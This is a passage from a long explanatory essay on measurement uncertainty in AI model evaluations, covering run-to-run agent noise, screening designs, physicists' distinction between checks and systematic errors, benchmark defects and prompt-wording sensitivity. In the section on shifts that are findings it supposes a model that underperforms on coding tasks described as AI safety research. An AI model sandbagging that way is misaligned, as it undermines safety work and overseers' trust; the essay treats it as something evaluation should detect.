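*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²,

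where σ is the noise on one pass. With σ = 0.8, the team would need about 10 passes per setting for a shift of 1 point and about 40 for half a point. Four passes are enough for 1.6 points. What the team should do with a shift once it has found one is a separate decision.

The team can vary some conditions without adding answer noise. To try another judge, it can have that judge grade the 2,000 baseline answers already on disk. Asking the model for fresh answers would add 0.57 points of error to the comparison. The team can also reuse the saved answers to vary any later step, such as the rule for extracting a number or for counting blanks. Any change in the score is then a real difference on those answers, though it might not appear on other questions. But a judge can grade the same answer inconsistently, so the team should have each judge grade part of the set twice.

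### How much agents vary from run to run

Short answers are fairly stable from run to run, but an agent's results can vary more because it takes dozens of steps, each dependent on the ones before. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The study combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

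With nothing changed between runs, the best and worst of ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation of a single run was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. This is consistent with the gaps between best and worst, since the range of ten draws averages about 3.1 standard deviations, or 4.6 points at the median. If an evaluator ran an agent once with the original prompt and once with a new one, the standard error of the change in score would be 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points.

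Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. In the simpler harness, Qwen3-32B's score had a standard deviation of 0.7 points at temperature 0.6 and 1.2 points at zero. Seryakov compares testing a model at temperature zero to judging a coin by flipping it once, which wrongly suggests that an agent would get the same result on every repeat. Rounding in the hardware and the way a server batches requests can still change which word the model chooses, and that choice affects the rest of the attempt. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then decided to "search" for a piece of code in the first and to "check" the source in the second. In the first, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

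*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports an even more extreme case. One agent's scores on a single task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, even though every run started from the same software state. This shows where the noise comes from, but a single task proves little about a benchmark average, in which many such swings partly cancel.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. In one of their comparisons, DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B tuned for programming, averaged 31.4% in one harness and 34.4% in the other. They ran it ten times in each, which puts the error on the 3-point shift at about 0.6 points, so the shift is almost certainly real. If they had run it only once in each, the error would have been 1.8 points and the same shift would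 not have been statistically significant.

Repeating runs is worthwhile even on a smaller budget. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, ran eight models three times on 105 maths problems, in two languages and with two prompting styles. Of the 12 rankings based on a single run, 10 put at least one pair of models in a different order from the majority of three runs. A second run removed about 83% of these reversals. Going from one run to three did not change which pairs of models differed significantly, so the reversals seem to have involved models that one run could not separate.

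### Changing seven conditions

Varying one condition at a time is simple and makes the cause of any change in score obvious, but it uses passes inefficiently. Suppose an evaluator has seven conditions with two settings each. Varying them one at a time takes eight combinations, the baseline and seven departures from it. Each departure gives information about only one condition, and the evaluator measures all seven shifts against the same baseline score. If that score happens to come out high, every change will appear to lower performance. Running extra passes at the baseline partly fixes this with little extra compute.

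The alternative is a crossed design, in which several conditions change together. Youden, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards, urged physicists to use one in his 1961 article *Systematic Errors in Physical Constants*. One of his examples was a measurement of gravity that used two rulers. With 32 drops for each ruler, the averages differed by 1.5 milligals, about eight times the error on the difference. Physicists had found such effects by changing conditions "one by one", and he thought a crossed design could find them with far fewer measurements.

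With three conditions, his plan needs four combinations. Suppose the team tries a new wording, a new inference engine and a new judge:

| Wording | Engine | Judge | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 72 |
| Old | New | New | 72 |
| New | Old | New | 68 |
| New | New | Old | 72 |

To find the effect of the wording, the team subtracts the average of the first two scores from the average of the last two. Each pair contains the old and new engine once and the old and new judge once, so the effects of the engine and judge cancel. The team can then regroup all four scores to find the effect of the engine, and again to find the effect of the judge.

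For seven conditions, Youden's plan uses eight combinations, with each condition at its old setting in four of them and at its new setting in the other four. Each effect is the difference between two averages of four scores, and its error is half as large as when conditions are changed one at a time. Matching that precision by changing one condition at a time would take four times as many measurements. Trying every combination would take 2⁷ = 128 measurements.

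With the team's noise and four passes per combination, the designs compare as follows:

| Design for seven conditions | Combinations | Passes | Error on each effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 8 | 32 | 0.57 |
| Eight-run screening | 8 | 32 | 0.28 |
| Twelve-run screening | 12 | 48 | 0.23 |
| Every combination | 128 | 512 | 0.07 |

The screening designs belong to a family that Plackett and Burman published in 1946. Chemists use them for *ruggedness tests*, which find out whether small changes in procedure alter the result of an analysis. *Experimental design and optimisation (4)* (2013), a guide for chemists by the Analytical Methods Committee, explains that the number of runs is always a multiple of four and that a design can handle one condition fewer than it has runs. Spare columns become dummy conditions, which change nothing, so their apparent effects show the size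 of the noise. In the guide's example, four instrument settings and three dummies share eight runs. The dummies have effects of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 units. One setting has an effect of 1.75, which is significant against that noise. Another has an effect of 1.25, which is not, partly because three dummies give only a rough estimate of the noise. An evaluator who has measured answer noise separately can use a better estimate.

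These savings are possible only if the conditions have no *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one does not depend on the setting of another. For the invented scores above, suppose the new wording produces long answers and the new judge marks long answers down, so that the two together lower the score by 4 points and nothing else has any effect. The calculation then gives −2 for the wording, −2 for the judge, and +2 for the engine, even though the engine had no effect. Changing one condition at a time would also have missed the problem, because every score would have been 72 and the team would have concluded that none of the three mattered.

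Youden argued that interactions are negligible in precise physical measurements because the changes are tiny, such as swapping one ruler for a nearly identical one. Evaluators can't assume interactions are negligible. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered the temperature to zero in the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11.0 points, while the score of another model, Devstral-2, did not change significantly. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Conducting Ruggedness Tests* (2021) calls for additional runs if the experimenter suspects interactions. A common choice is to repeat the design with every setting swapped. For seven conditions, this makes 16 combinations in total and prevents an interaction between two conditions from being mistaken for the effect of a third.

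Testing only two settings per condition is another restriction, and it is a bigger problem for prompts than for chemistry. A chemist can choose a moderately high and a moderately low temperature and expect the temperatures in between to behave accordingly, but prompt wordings have no such order. If the team had tried only its baseline and its third wording, it would have seen a shift of 0.6 points and probably stopped investigating wording. Screening is useful for deciding which conditions to study further when the list is long. *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?* (Box and Bisgaard, 1992) likewise presents it as a way to find the few factors with major effects. A condition that shows an effect in screening still needs to be tested at more settings, and one that shows none may have an effect that the two chosen settings happened to miss.

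Unlike a chemist, who pays for every new combination of conditions, an evaluator pays only for passes, so 128 combinations with one pass each cost the same as eight combinations with 16. Running all 128 may be affordable for short questions, and it would also measure the interactions. It is rarely affordable for agents, because 128 runs of SWE-bench Verified would mean 64,000 attempts, more than the whole of Bjarnason and colleagues' study. The invented team has only five conditions, so it can vary them one at a time. It can also combine every wording with every judge, because regrading stored answers requires no new passes.

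### The poker experiment

Seryakov tested how often a model raises at poker against opponents with different names, using both a sequence of single changes and a small crossed design. His conclusion changed each time he added a condition. The opponent's surname was always Smith, and the first names came from the most popular American baby names of 2024, five for boys and five for girls. At each of two temperatures, he did 400 runs per name and 1,000 with no name, for a total of 10,000 runs.

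His first comparison, of one male and one female name, could never have shown that the model was sexist, however many runs he made, because he couldn't separate the effect of sex from the effect of the particular names. Ten names begin to separate the two, but a claim about sex still rests on only five names a side. If the model's true raise rate varied between names with a standard deviation of 5 points, then with 400 runs per name the standard error on the difference between the sexes would be about 3.5 points. Unlimited runs would only reduce it to 3.2, while twenty names a side, with 400 runs each, would reduce it to 1.8. So his second conclusion, that the model wasn't sexist and merely favoured certain names, was also too strong, because he could have missed a sex bias of a few points.

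At a raise rate of 50%, where the noise is greatest, the standard error is 2.5 points for a name and 1.6 for the version without a name. The runs are separate, so their random errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and the standard error of a name's shift is √(2.5² + 1.6²), or about 3 points. The shift for a single name must therefore be about 6 points to be significant on its own.

But there are 20 such comparisons, ten names at two temperatures, and one of them should cross the 5% line by chance even if names have no effect on the model's answers. Barlow likewise tells physicists to expect about one deviation of two standard errors in 20 checks. To keep the risk of any false alarm near 5%, Seryakov would need shifts of about 9 points. The risk is greater when comparing only the highest and lowest names. If all ten names had the same true raise rate, the highest and lowest observed rates would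 still differ by 7.7 points on average, and by the range test the gap would have to exceed about 11 points to count as real. That threshold applies to contrasts like the one he draws between Charlotte and Emma.

His third conclusion was that the favoured names change with the temperature. Testing this means comparing two shifts, each with an error of 3 points, so the error on their difference is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. A name might have a shift of 7 points at temperature 0.7 and 2 points at temperature 1. Only the first is significant, so the name would drop off the list of biases. Yet the change of 5 points is only 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Lists of significant names at two temperatures would differ somewhat even if temperature had no effect on the biases.

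Seryakov's post doesn't directly test whether temperature affects some names differently from others, but the data he collected would allow it. For each name, he could subtract the raise rate at temperature 0.7 from the rate at 1, then calculate the standard deviation of the ten changes. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points, and one above about 4.8 would be good evidence that the effect varies by name.

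Large enough shifts in those plots can show that an opponent's name affects how this model plays this hand, which is the conclusion he thinks survived. Showing which names the model favours at which temperature would require allowing for the number of comparisons. The results also cover only one weak hand, because the experiment is equivalent to a single evaluation question repeated 10,000 times. He would need about 2,200 runs per name and 5,500 without a name, at each temperature, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in one name's bias between the temperatures.

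## Telling mistakes and findings apart from uncertainties

The invented team now knows that rewording the instruction moves its score by up to 2.2 points, and it has no evidence that the order of the examples matters. Seryakov would have the team add the wording effect to its error bar or limit its claim to the wording it used. Barlow would object to starting there, because he thinks that changing something that shouldn't matter is usually a way of looking for mistakes, and that mistakes don't belong in an error bar.

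### Checks that pass

In *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, Barlow caricatures a way of estimating systematic error. A physicist chooses *cuts*, the thresholds that decide which particle collisions enter the analysis, and gets a result. The physicist then changes the cuts by arbitrary amounts until time, money or the supervisor's patience runs out, adds the resulting shifts in the result in quadrature, and calls the total a systematic error. If anyone objects, the physicist describes it as "conservative". Barlow calls this procedure "nonsense" and complains that graduate students learn it from one another.

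He doesn't object to changing the cuts. A looser cut lets in more of the wanted particles and more background, but after the physicist corrects for both, the new result should agree with the old one. If it does, the analysis has passed a *check*, and the physicist should do nothing further.

Barlow gives three reasons for leaving passed checks out of the error. Including them is inconsistent, because the physicist decides there is no effect and then allows for one. It penalises diligent physicists, because every extra check makes the quoted error larger. It also inflates errors across the field. Barlow points to the experiments at LEP, a former collider at CERN, whose results agreed with one another and with theory far better than their stated errors implied.

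The penalty for checking more conditions can be large. Each of the team's shifts has an error of 0.57 points, so even a condition with no effect will typically appear to move the score by about that much. If the team checked ten such conditions and added the shifts in quadrature, they would contribute about 0.57 × √10 = 1.8 points. This would raise the total error from 1.9 to 2.6 points, while a team that had checked nothing would still report 1.9.

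The team varied the order of the examples as a check. It expected any order to work, since the examples only show the model how short an answer should be, but Verma's result had shown how wrong that expectation can be. Scores varied by 0.7 points across the five orders, no more than noise would produce, so the team reports that it tried five orders and adds nothing to the error bar. If a smaller effect would matter, the team should run more passes, because adding the 0.7 points to the error bar would mostly add noise.

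Some checks neither clearly pass nor clearly fail. Barlow accepts a discrepancy below one standard error and rejects one above four. In between, he considers how many checks the physicist ran and whether an effect would make sense. For example, he would more readily believe that data differ when taken in summer than when taken on Tuesdays.

Porter, in *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, describes a borderline case from BaBar, a collaboration of about 600 physicists in California. In August 2001 it published a value of 0.59 for a measure of the difference between matter and antimatter. Seven months later, with about twice the data, it got 0.75. If the datasets had been independent, the standard error on this change of 0.16 would have been 0.17, which would not have been a concern. But the second dataset contained the first, so the results should have agreed more closely, and the change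 was about 2.2 standard errors. Chance would produce one that large about 3% of the time. The collaboration searched hard for a problem but wasn't alarmed, because it runs many such comparisons.

### Checks that fail

When a check clearly fails, Barlow advises the physicist to look for a mistake, first in the check itself, where it often is, and then in the main analysis. If both seem sound, the effect may be real and make sense in hindsight. For example, a physicist whose ruler gives different lengths after lunch may realise that the laboratory warms up in the afternoon and the ruler expands. If there is still no explanation, the physicist should ask colleagues, see what other experiments did, and add the discrepancy to the systematic error only as a last resort.

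His example of what can go wrong involves a calorimeter, a device that measures a particle's energy. The true energy for a signal *x* is *x* + 0.3*x*², but the physicist assumes a straight line. Fitted to signals between 0 and 1, the line has a slope of 1.3 and an intercept of −0.05. As a check, the physicist fits the lower and upper halves of the range separately and gets slopes of 1.15 and 1.45, a difference far too large to be chance. Suppose the physicist doesn't realise that the relationship is curved and simply quotes the slope as 1.3 ± 0.15. The formula shows how well that error would work:

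| Signal | True energy | Energy from the line | Actual error | Error allowed by ± 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 2.55 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 12.50 | 6.45 | 6.05 | 0.75 |

The quoted error is three times too large at a signal of 1, which is inside the calibrated range, and eight times too small at a signal of 5. No single value would be right at both signals, but fitting a curve would solve the problem.

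### Is rewording a prompt a check?

In *Practical statistics for particle physics*, Barlow (2019) counts a variation as an uncertainty if the physicist expects it to have an effect and knows how far to vary the condition. Suppose the energy scale of a detector is uncertain by 1%, and the analysis keeps only particles within a certain range of masses. Moving that range by 1% shows how much the uncertain energy scale affects the result. This variation meets both criteria, so the change in the result belongs in the systematic error. Widening the range by an arbitrary amount to see whether the result holds up is only a check.

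BaBar sorted its variations in much the same way. Porter calls a test for mistakes a "blind check". An example is comparing results from the earlier and later parts of the data, where nobody expects to need a correction. An "educated check" measures a known source of bias, such as the dependence of the detector's calculated efficiency on a theoretical model. Educated checks contribute to the systematic error, while blind checks that pass do not.

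Prompt wording fits neither category well. Evaluators expect it to have some effect, which makes it an uncertainty by Barlow's first question, but nobody knows how far to vary it, which makes it a check by his second. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) put increasing numbers of typos into benchmark questions, and the accuracy of two large open-weight models mostly kept falling. The second question matters because an evaluator who included that fall in the error bar could make the bar almost any size by choosing the number of typos.

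Physicists face a similar problem when they must choose between computer models of the background, since the difference between two models has no natural unit either. Barlow lets them include that difference as an uncertainty, though he calls his formulas for doing so "ballpark estimates". He adds that if the difference isn't small, they have a problem, and possibly an opportunity to learn how the models differ.

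The same approach seems reasonable for prompts. The team can't define one standard deviation of wording, but it can explain how it chose the wordings. It wrote all four alternatives before seeing any scores, and each is one a competent evaluator might have used. The spread of the scores therefore indicates how much the result depends on who wrote the instruction. That justifies including a small shift in the systematic uncertainty after a search for faults has found none. When the shift is large, Barlow's objection applies in full.

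### The sixth wording

The team asks a colleague for a sixth wording, runs it four times, and gets a score of 51.0%. That is 21 points below the baseline, and including it would increase the range across wordings from 2.2 to 22.1 points.

Following Barlow, the team first looks for a fault in the check. The other five wordings ask for a one-sentence answer, but the colleague left that instruction out. The model wrote long explanations, and 590 of its 2,000 replies reached the 1,000-token limit before giving an answer, compared with fewer than 1% under each of the other wordings. The judge marked all 590 wrong. It marked 1,020 of the 1,410 finished replies (72%) right.

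The team can't use the 72%, because the questions that prompt long replies may be harder or easier than the rest. It restores the request for one sentence and reruns the wording, which now scores 72.4%. The repaired wording is almost identical to the third, which scored 72.6%, so the team keeps its original five and adds nothing for the sixth.

If the team had included the 51.0 instead, its error bar would have had the same fault as the calorimeter's. It would have been far too large for anyone who asks for a short answer, and possibly too small for someone with a 300-token limit who doesn't ask for one.

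Messing had the same problem with his fifth MMLU prompt. Counting its cut-off replies as wrong would have turned prompt wording from one of the smallest sources of uncertainty in his results into the largest.

Evaluators can catch this kind of fault by recording why each answer failed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, and separated wrong answers from refusals, cut-off replies and errors in the test software. Of 5,823 failures, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% were cut-off replies. Even a small share of cut-off replies can matter under strict scoring. The benchmark groups its questions into families of four, and a model gets full credit for a family only if it is right every time. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached the output limit in 2.0% of its attempts, but these affected 14.7% of the families.

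The team read its logs because the score of 51.0 looked wrong. It had no such reason to check the 73.1 from its fifth wording, although a fault can also raise a score, for instance if the judge accepts an answer that merely repeats the question. Barlow describes this bias among physicists. When a result disagrees with the accepted value, they look for a bug and probably find one, and they stop looking only when the result agrees. Some physicists therefore add an unknown offset to the result and remove it only after they have finished the analysis. An evaluator could count cut-off and unreadable replies at every setting, and have someone who hasn't seen the scores read a sample of the logs.

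### Mistakes that no variation reveals

Changing the prompt wouldn't reveal an error in the answer key, because the same key applies to every prompt. Evaluators have to go through the tasks themselves to find such errors.

Before its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark from Anthropic's memory experiment, went through human review, automated auditing and deliberate attempts to cheat its tests. Within months, users had filed more than 50 defect reports. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues then audited all 89 tasks (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). One AI agent collected each task's files, previous attempts and user reports, and a second looked for defects using a fixed set of categories. A third challenged the second agent's conclusions and reran the reference solution. The benchmark's maintainers reviewed the proposed repairs, which covered 28 tasks.

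In 57% of the repaired tasks, the instructions didn't match the grading code. One task's grading code required the agent to leave a database file unchanged down to the last byte, but this requirement wasn't in the instructions. In 43% of the repaired tasks, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the computing resources were too limited for a correct solution or the grading code to run reliably. Some tasks had more than one defect.

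Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. Some scores rose by more than 10 points. The ranking stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, though some agents moved by up to three places. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained over 7 points more than the overall trend predicted, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. This fits the difficulty of the repaired tasks, since 19 of them were hard and making a hard task solvable only helps an agent that can solve it.

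Wider error bars on the old scores would have been a poor substitute for these repairs. Symmetrical bars would have implied that the defects were as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but the defects mostly lowered scores. Using the same width for every agent would also have hidden that the defects lowered strong agents' scores the most.

Audits miss defects too. The automated part of this audit flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired. That overlap may overstate its accuracy, because its flags influenced the choice of tasks to repair. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compared a different audit of the same benchmark with a separate set of repairs. That audit found 14 of the 21 known defects and flagged 11 tasks that the repairs hadn't touched.

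Other benchmarks have problems comparable to Terminal-Bench's. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in an earlier version of that programming benchmark. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of them. The invented team should check a sample of its own reference answers before it spends more effort on varying the prompt.

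### How much wording moves a score

Sometimes the search for a cause finds a real effect. Buchanan and colleagues found a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT 5.4. The gap closed when they gave the agents more time, and the 30-point gap for GPT 5.4 mini shrank to 5. Most of the difference therefore came from how quickly the agents worked under each harness, and an evaluator can account for it by stating the time limit.

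Estimates of the effect of prompt wording range from less than one point to 76. The highest comes from a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, which Messing cites for the finding that formatting choices alone could change a model's accuracy by that much. The study is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, and later work suggests that some of the sensitivity reported in such studies came from how researchers scored the answers.

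In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with a language model as judge, and also by fixed rules where such rules existed. On multiple-choice tests, the fixed rule compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. Under this rule, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge scored its answers, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models was also much more stable with the judge, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

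On a set of maths problems, a scoring program that recognised different ways of writing the same expression gave results about as stable as the judge's. Stability depended on whether the scoring method could recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, so the judge wasn't essential.

A benchmark's average score can stay stable while many individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the questions. On the rest, some templates helped and others hurt, and the changes largely cancelled in the average. They would cancel less on a short test. If half of a benchmark's questions were coin flips under each new wording, the score would vary by about 1.6 points on 500 questions and about 5 points on 50.

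Romanou and colleagues make prompts look more important, partly because they include much rougher changes. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways meant to preserve the meaning. For each kind of change, they recorded how far accuracy fell under the most damaging version. These are the average falls, in points, for four of their eight models:

| Model | Typos and other word damage | Characters added around the prompt | Extra context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
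|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words lowered every model's score. Of the eight models, only GPT-5 lost more than 1.2 points when the questions were paraphrased. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the questions easier to read. Adding characters such as spaces and quotation marks caused a 21.6-point drop. An evaluator should check the logs before treating a drop like that as a property of the model.

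The figures in the table probably exceed the typical effect, because each comes from the worst version of a change. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so they can't separate the effect of a prompt from ordinary variation between runs. They treat their estimate of the variance due to prompts as an upper limit. The same problem affects their finding that a single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, because models with similar scores can swap places on a rerun with the same prompt.

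Kelly and colleagues measured how consistent single answers are. Each family in their benchmark has one original question and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or picture layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

Much of this fall comes from requiring all 16 answers to be correct. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly on all four attempts. If its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, it would succeed on the whole family 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the time, and its actual rate was 80.5%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions that it got right only on some attempts.

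Some variants really were harder. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while few failed on the other three questions. But Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one model in a test panel had failed on it, so the benchmark can't show how much an ordinary rewording would change a score. Some variants also have different correct answers, so they are closer to new questions than to rewordings.

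With a capable recent model, clean rewordings and scoring based on the meaning of answers, an evaluator should probably expect the average score to move by a point or two. Messing's four acceptable prompts differed by 1.4 points, and the invented team's five wordings by 2.2. A difference of 10 points is more likely to be a fault, though GPT-5's results with paraphrases are a reason to check first. The team's claim is about questions asked plainly, so if it also wants to measure how well the model handles typos, it should report a second score, preferably with typos as frequent as those in real users' messages.

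### When the shift is the result

A condition can also fail a check because it reveals something worth knowing about the model. Suppose an evaluator describes the same coding tasks to a model in two ways, once as AI safety research and once as research into making AI more capable. The model completes 30% of the tasks when they are described as safety research and 40% when they are described as capabilities research, and the logs show no fault in the test.

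An evaluator who saw the description as only a choice of wording might average the two results and report 35% ± 5%. That would hide that the model does worse work when it believes the work is for safety. A second model might show no gap, so the same change of description could be just a check on one model but expose a serious problem in another.

Seryakov's poker experiment, for example, was meant to measure how much an opponent's name changes the way a model plays a hand, when it should make no difference. Including that change in an error bar on the average raise rate would have hidden the result.

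Statistical tests can't distinguish a finding from an ordinary sensitivity, because both are real shifts. The evaluator has to ask whether anyone would want to know about the shift for its own sake. People who rely on a model for safety research would want to know if it were worse at it. Nobody needs to know that the invented team's fifth wording scored 1.1 points above its baseline, unless the wordings that scored well had something in common. The team rereads its five wordings, finds no pattern, and keeps the effect of wording as an uncertainty.

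## Turning the spread of scores into an uncertainty

The hypothetical team has decided to count wording as an uncertainty and now needs to turn five scores between 70.9% and 73.1% into a single number. It also needs a number for the judge. The team's own judge marked 72.0% of the 2,000 stored baseline answers correct, while two other language models marked 74.4% and 70.5% of them correct.

Seryakov calls this step an art and suggests only that the researcher might take the maximum and minimum of the variations. Barlow holds that the ordinary rules for errors still apply, and says in his lectures that a physicist who writes 12.2 ± 0.3 ± 0.4 could equally write 12.2 ± 0.5. Those rules work on standard deviations, so the team should end up with an estimate of a standard deviation whichever recipe it uses, but several popular recipes don't give one.

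### Recipes for one condition

The best-founded method requires a quantity with a known uncertainty. Suppose a result *R* depends on a quantity *a*, whose best estimate is *a*₀ with standard deviation σ. Barlow calculates *R* at *a*₀, *a*₀ + σ and *a*₀ − σ, and quotes the resulting change in *R* as the error.

The team could do this if people had regraded a sample of its answers. Suppose they found that the judge accepts 6% of wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and never rejects a right one. If the true score is *p*, the measured score is *p* + 0.06(1 − *p*), so a measured 72.0% means a true score of 70.2%. The true score would be 70.8% at an acceptance rate of 4% and 69.6% at 8%. The team would correct its result to 70.2% and quote an uncertainty of 0.6 points for the judge.

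The team has no such figure for wording and no human grades yet. It has to work from the scores themselves, and the usual recipes give quite different answers:

| Recipe | Wording (points) | Judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Half-range | 1.1 | 1.95 |
| Range/√12 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Standard deviation | 0.89 | 1.97 |
| Separate upward and downward errors | +1.1, −1.1 | +2.4, −1.5 |

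The range describes only the settings tried. Writing it after a ± sign overstates even their spread, because 72.0 ± 2.2 covers an interval twice as wide as the one the scores occupy. Using half the range gives 72.0 ± 1.1, which runs from the lowest score to the highest. But a reader who takes the 1.1 for a standard deviation will expect about a third of wordings to fall outside that interval, when none of the five did.

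Dividing the range by √12 gives the standard deviation of a quantity that could lie anywhere between two known limits, with no value more likely than another. If the limits are *w* apart, the average squared distance from the midpoint is *w*²/12, so the standard deviation is *w*/√12, or 0.29*w*. The rule appears in the international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, published by JCGM (2008), a joint committee of measurement and standards organisations. In one of its examples, a handbook lists the thermal expansion coefficient of copper as 16.52 millionths per degree, with an error that should not exceed 0.40. The limits are 0.80 apart, so the standard uncertainty is 0.23. NIST's *Type B Evaluation of Standard Uncertainty* calls equal likelihood a reasonable default, but suggests a triangular distribution when values near the middle are more likely, which replaces √12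 with √24.

Evaluators sometimes know the limits a score must fall between. If a leaderboard rounds to whole percentages, a displayed 72% means a score between 71.5% and 72.5%, so rounding contributes 0.29 points of uncertainty. If a crash had destroyed 40 of the team's 2,000 answers before grading, the score would be 2 points higher with all 40 right than with all 40 wrong, so the loss would contribute 0.58 points.

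The lowest and highest of five scores are not limits of this kind, because the score under a sixth wording could easily fall outside them. Even if scores under all reasonable wordings were spread evenly over some interval, five scores would span only two thirds of that interval on average, and three would span half. Allowing for this raises the figure for wording from 0.64 to 0.95 and the figure for the judge from 1.13 to 2.25.

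The standard deviation across settings is

*s* = √( Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1) ),

where the *x*ᵢ are the *n* scores and *x̄* is their average. It uses every score, whereas the range depends on two. It estimates how far scores typically lie from the average of the population that the settings came from, so it is the recipe to use when such a population exists.

Separate upward and downward errors keep the direction of each shift. The team could write its result as 72.0 with judge errors of +2.4 and −1.5. Most of this asymmetry comes from which judge the team chose as the baseline. If it had started with its strictest judge, the same three scores would have given 70.5 with errors of +3.9 and −0. Barlow advises physicists to quote a single symmetric error whenever the difference between the two errors is small enough to ignore. JCGM also mentions the option of moving the result to the midpoint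 of asymmetric limits.

The status of the settings matters as much as the scores. Barlow gives different formulas for different cases, and they give these results for the team's own judge and the most generous one:

- If the team prefers its own judge and uses the other as an alternative, it quotes the whole difference, 72.0 ± 2.4.
- If the two judges are equally good, it quotes their average and the difference divided by √2, which gives 73.2 ± 1.7.
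- If they are the two extremes of what a judge could do, it quotes the average and the difference divided by √12, which gives 73.2 ± 0.7.

The arithmetic is easy, as Barlow says, but the same two scores can give an uncertainty of 0.7 or 2.4 depending on what the team believes about its judges. Seryakov has a point, and JCGM agrees with him more than Barlow's tone would suggest, since its guide calls the evaluation of uncertainty "neither a routine task nor a purely mathematical one".

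### The range grows with the number of settings

Suppose scores under different wordings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.89 points. A team that tries more wordings has more chances of drawing an unusually high or low one, so its range will tend to be larger. The average range of *n* draws is the standard deviation multiplied by a number that statisticians call *d*₂(*n*). SAS's *D2 Function*, a page from the manual of a statistics program, gives it as

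*d*₂(*n*) = ∫ [ 1 − (1 − Φ(*x*))ⁿ − Φ(*x*)ⁿ ] d*x*,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that one draw from a standard normal distribution falls below *x*. The expression in brackets is the probability that *x* lies between the smallest and largest of the *n* draws, and adding it up over all values of *x* gives the average distance between them. For the wordings, this works out as follows:

| Wordings tried | Average range | Average half-range | Average range/√12 | Average standard deviation |
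|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.37 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.29 | 0.89 |

The model is equally sensitive to wording in every row, but a team that quotes the half-range after trying 100 wordings will report about twice the uncertainty of a team that tried five. Quoting the half-range therefore also penalises the more careful team. The standard deviation comes out a little low in small samples and then levels off. The half-range matches the true standard deviation at about four settings, which is why both methods give almost the same figure for the team's three judges. When a published study reports only a range, dividing it by *d*₂(*n*) estimates the standard deviation. For the team's five wordings, that gives 2.2/2.33, or 0.95.

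A range is still useful for comparing models tested on the same fixed set of prompts. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) used it to compare ten small open-weight models on five benchmarks, with 500 questions from each. They wrote five variants of every prompt and defined spread as the highest accuracy minus the lowest across four of them. On SST-2, where the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, the spread ranged from 2.8 points for one model to 91.6 for another.

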